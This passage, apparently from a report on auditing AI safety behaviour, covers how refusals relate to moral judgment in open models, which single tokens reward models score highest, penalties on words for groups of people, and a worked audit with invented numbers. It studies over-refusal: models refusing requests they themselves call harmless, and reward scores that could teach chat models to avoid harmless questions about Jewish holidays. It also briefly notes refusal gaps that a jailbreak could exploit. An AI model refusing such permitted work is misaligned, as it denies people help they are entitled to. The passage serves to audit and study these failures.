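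Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which internal information refusals depend on. The main experiment used 42 pairs of matched requests to OLMo-3, an open model. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activity from one request in each pair into the other and measured how much the model's refusal and its moral judgment changed. The moral judgment changed more as the copied part covered more of the model's moral information, but the effect on refusal stopped growing once the copied part included a single direction for harm.

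About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the refusal rate fell from 25% to 0%, while the score for moral judgment hardly changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). So in OLMo-3, answering a question about right and wrong draws on much more information than refusing does. An auditor who asks for a thoughtful example of harmlessness could get one based on considerations that don't affect the model's refusals.

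This finding may not apply to other models. In Llama 3.1, refusal seemed to depend on broad moral information, and the result for Qwen2.5 was unclear. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, responded to harm, but its own written reasoning could change whether it refused.

### The replies that reward models score highest

A reward model only outputs a score for each reply, so it can't describe harmlessness in words. Developers use these scores to train chat models, so the highest-scoring replies are more direct evidence of what training encourages than a description would be.

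In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Trying every token guarantees finding the highest-scoring one, whereas prompt optimization can miss the highest-scoring text. The table shows the three highest-scoring words for each model, ignoring repeats that differ only in capitals or spacing.

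| Reward model | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | love, joy, potential |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | love, joy, happiness |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | love, life, joy |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | love, felicity, sonder |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | life, love, disputed |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | love, life, happiness |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | love, life, happiness |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | love, subjective, life |
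| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom, love, life |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | love, happiness, life |

("Sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012, is the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

Eight of the ten models give the same top answer, but the rest of the ranking differs considerably, even between models from the same developer. GRM-Gemma2-2B gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violence, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues infer that the first model learned more from ratings of harmlessness and the second more from ratings of helpfulness.

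The top answer can also depend on small differences. GRM-Llama3.2-3B gave "freedom" 3.36 points and "LOVE" 3.25, a tiny lead given that its lowest score was −11.44. Writing "love" in lowercase lowered its score by nearly a full point. Concluding from this one question that the model values freedom above love would be risky.

### Framing, familiar words and groups of people

Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference to the scores, but asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse them. Some replies, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both the best and the worst thing, and many others scored badly for both. The models also made finer distinctions among positive words when the question was about the best thing. When it was about the worst, they made finer distinctions among negative words on average, although only five of the ten models showed this pattern.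 Human raters usually pick the better of two replies, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies, the differences that matter most for preventing harm.

More common words tended to score higher. This held for all ten models when the question was about the best thing, but positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suggest that reward models inherit this effect from the language models they are built on. The raters could also be responsible, since Zhang and colleagues found that people rate predictable text as more helpful.

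Several models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected replies of the training data. The reward model would then learn to penalize the words themselves, as some hate-speech detectors flag any mention of "Muslim" or "mosque".

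These scores may reflect a penalty on any mention of the groups, which the researchers call linguistic erasure, rather than a learned association between the groups and badness. In a search for replies of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring replies for both the greatest thing and the worst thing. A model that had learned to treat Jews as bad should have scored the word highly for "worst". Penalizing any mention could still do harm, for example if a chat model learned from these scores to avoid harmless questions about Jewish holidays.

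### Can one token reveal anything?

Reward models learn from full answers, usually several sentences long, so their scores for single tokens may mean little. This objection is strongest for the lowest scores. Hardly any rater has had to judge a fragment of code as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so the model is extrapolating, as an image classifier does when it is given static. The objection is weaker for "love", which is a more natural reply to a question that asks for one word.

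Christian and colleagues respond partly by using a version of GCG to search for longer replies that GRM-Gemma2-2B scores highly. Many of the results resembled the single-token replies. The best three-token reply was "LIFE" with asterisks and a period, which scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token. A longer one praised "authentic Love" in broken English and scored 9.7. Others declared the question subjective. The theme of love therefore isn't limited to one-token replies, but the search covered only one of the ten models, and a chat model is unlikely to write such garbled text.

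Their comparison with people is a better test, because it uses complete answers. EloEverything is a website where visitors see two things, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The researchers took its ranking of about 7,500 items, based on 1.8 million choices, and had the reward models score the same items as the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

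τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

The average rank correlation between the models and people was 0.29, which means they put about 64% of pairs in the same order. Unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Between two reward models, the average was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

"Black people" ranked around 200th among the visitors but 6,591st on average among the models, so the use of single tokens does not fully explain the low scores for groups. The visitors were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, but these differences seem too small to explain such a gap.

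A model's top token can also be a poor predictor of what it puts first in the comparison. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, much as their top tokens would suggest, but GRM-Llama3-8B put "Sports bra" first even though its top token was also "LOVE".

### Where the preferences come from

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the same group (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used 54 variants of the question, half about good things and half about bad ones. They compared words for individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with words for relationships, such as "love" and "family". For the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. On average, five of the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens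 were about relationships and none were about achievement. The difference between "freedom" and "love" was therefore part of a wider pattern, though a single question was weak evidence for it.

The pattern was already present in the language models that the reward models were built on. To find the words on which two language models differ most, Christian and colleagues calculated for each token

difference = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

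where p is the token's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. Suppose that Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. The difference is 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35. If Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million, the ratio is far larger, but the difference is only about 0.000007. The formula thus ignores tokens that neither model would ever write.

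For the original question, "Freedom" had the highest difference and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes. This is a better reply to the objection about single tokens, because language models learn to predict the next token.

The group then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data. The gap narrowed early in training but had not closed after 77,000 human preferences. With another dataset, the two models became similar after roughly 100,000 preferences, but a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both at that point. Reward models from another developer had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, but their training method also preserves more of the original language model.

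A reward model's favorite reply need not be the chat model's. In theory, training produces a chat model with

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The lead of "freedom" over "LOVE" was about 0.11. With β at 1, this would raise the odds of "freedom" against "LOVE" by about 12%, and with β at 10 it would triple them. If "LOVE" had been ten times as likely before training, it would remain the more likely answer in both cases. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the biases they found carry over to finished chat models. To find out, an auditor has to test the chat model itself.

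### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose that an auditor asks a chat model for 200 harmless answers to questions about medicines, chemicals and weapons. In fresh conversations, the model accepts 194 of them as harmless. The auditor reads the answers and infers a rule, which is that the model helps unless its reply would give someone practical means of hurting a person. The auditor then uses this rule to predict whether the model will answer or refuse 200 new borderline requests, and gets 120 right. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

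The model's generator-evaluator consistency is 194 out of 200, or 97%. The auditor should also have the model write harmful answers and check that it rejects them, in case it calls everything harmless. Even perfect scores on both tests wouldn't show whether the model uses the same standard when it decides to refuse.

The score of 120 out of 200 (60%) measures the fidelity of the examples as the auditor understood them. To interpret it, the auditor needs to know which predictions failed.

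| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts an answer | 70 | 60 |
| Rule predicts a refusal | 20 | 50 |

The model refused 110 of the requests, so someone who always predicted a refusal would have been right 55% of the time. The rule improves on this by only five points, which could easily be luck with 200 requests. The auditor has therefore learned almost nothing from the examples about how the model handles borderline requests.

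Before blaming the examples, the auditor should rule out two other explanations. The model may decide partly at random, so the auditor should send each request several times. If the model gives its usual decision only 80% of the time, even the best rule will be right only about 80% of the time. The auditor may also have misread the examples, so it helps to have other people infer a rule from the same 200 answers. They may notice, for instance, that many of the harmless answers are refusals or just advise seeing a doctor. Such answers are harmless whatever the request, so they don't show when the model is willing to help.

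The auditor should then look at the 60 requests that the model unexpectedly refused. Suppose independent reviewers consider 50 of them harmless. For each of the 50, the auditor asks the model in a fresh conversation whether the request could cause harm, much as Zhao and colleagues did. If the model answers "no" for 40, it is refusing requests that it classifies as harmless when asked, and better examples of harmlessness would not have predicted those refusals. For the other ten, the model's classification is stricter than its examples suggested, and near misses might have revealed this.

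To find out what triggers the 40 refusals, the auditor can change one detail of a request at a time. If the model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program but will explain how to "stop" it, the word matters more than the danger. Because some reward models penalize any mention of certain groups, the auditor should also compare requests such as a wedding toast and a Jewish wedding toast. Translating the requests would show whether the refusals depend on the language.

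The auditor should also ask the model whether each of the 20 requests it unexpectedly answered is harmful. If the model calls a request harmful but answered it anyway, its refusals have a gap that a jailbreak could exploit. If it calls the request harmless, either the auditor's rule was too strict or the model failed to recognize a danger, and the reviewers can decide which.

The auditor should count wrongful refusals and unsafe answers separately, as the safety tests in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* do, because a model can avoid all unsafe answers by refusing everything. The auditor should then test the revised rule on requests that weren't used to revise it. For 200 new requests, drawn at random from the kind of borderline requests that concern the auditor, the formula that Yan and colleagues use gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points at a 5% risk. A revised rule that predicts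 160 of them (80%) correctly would therefore be a real improvement on always predicting a refusal, provided the model still refuses only about 55% of them.
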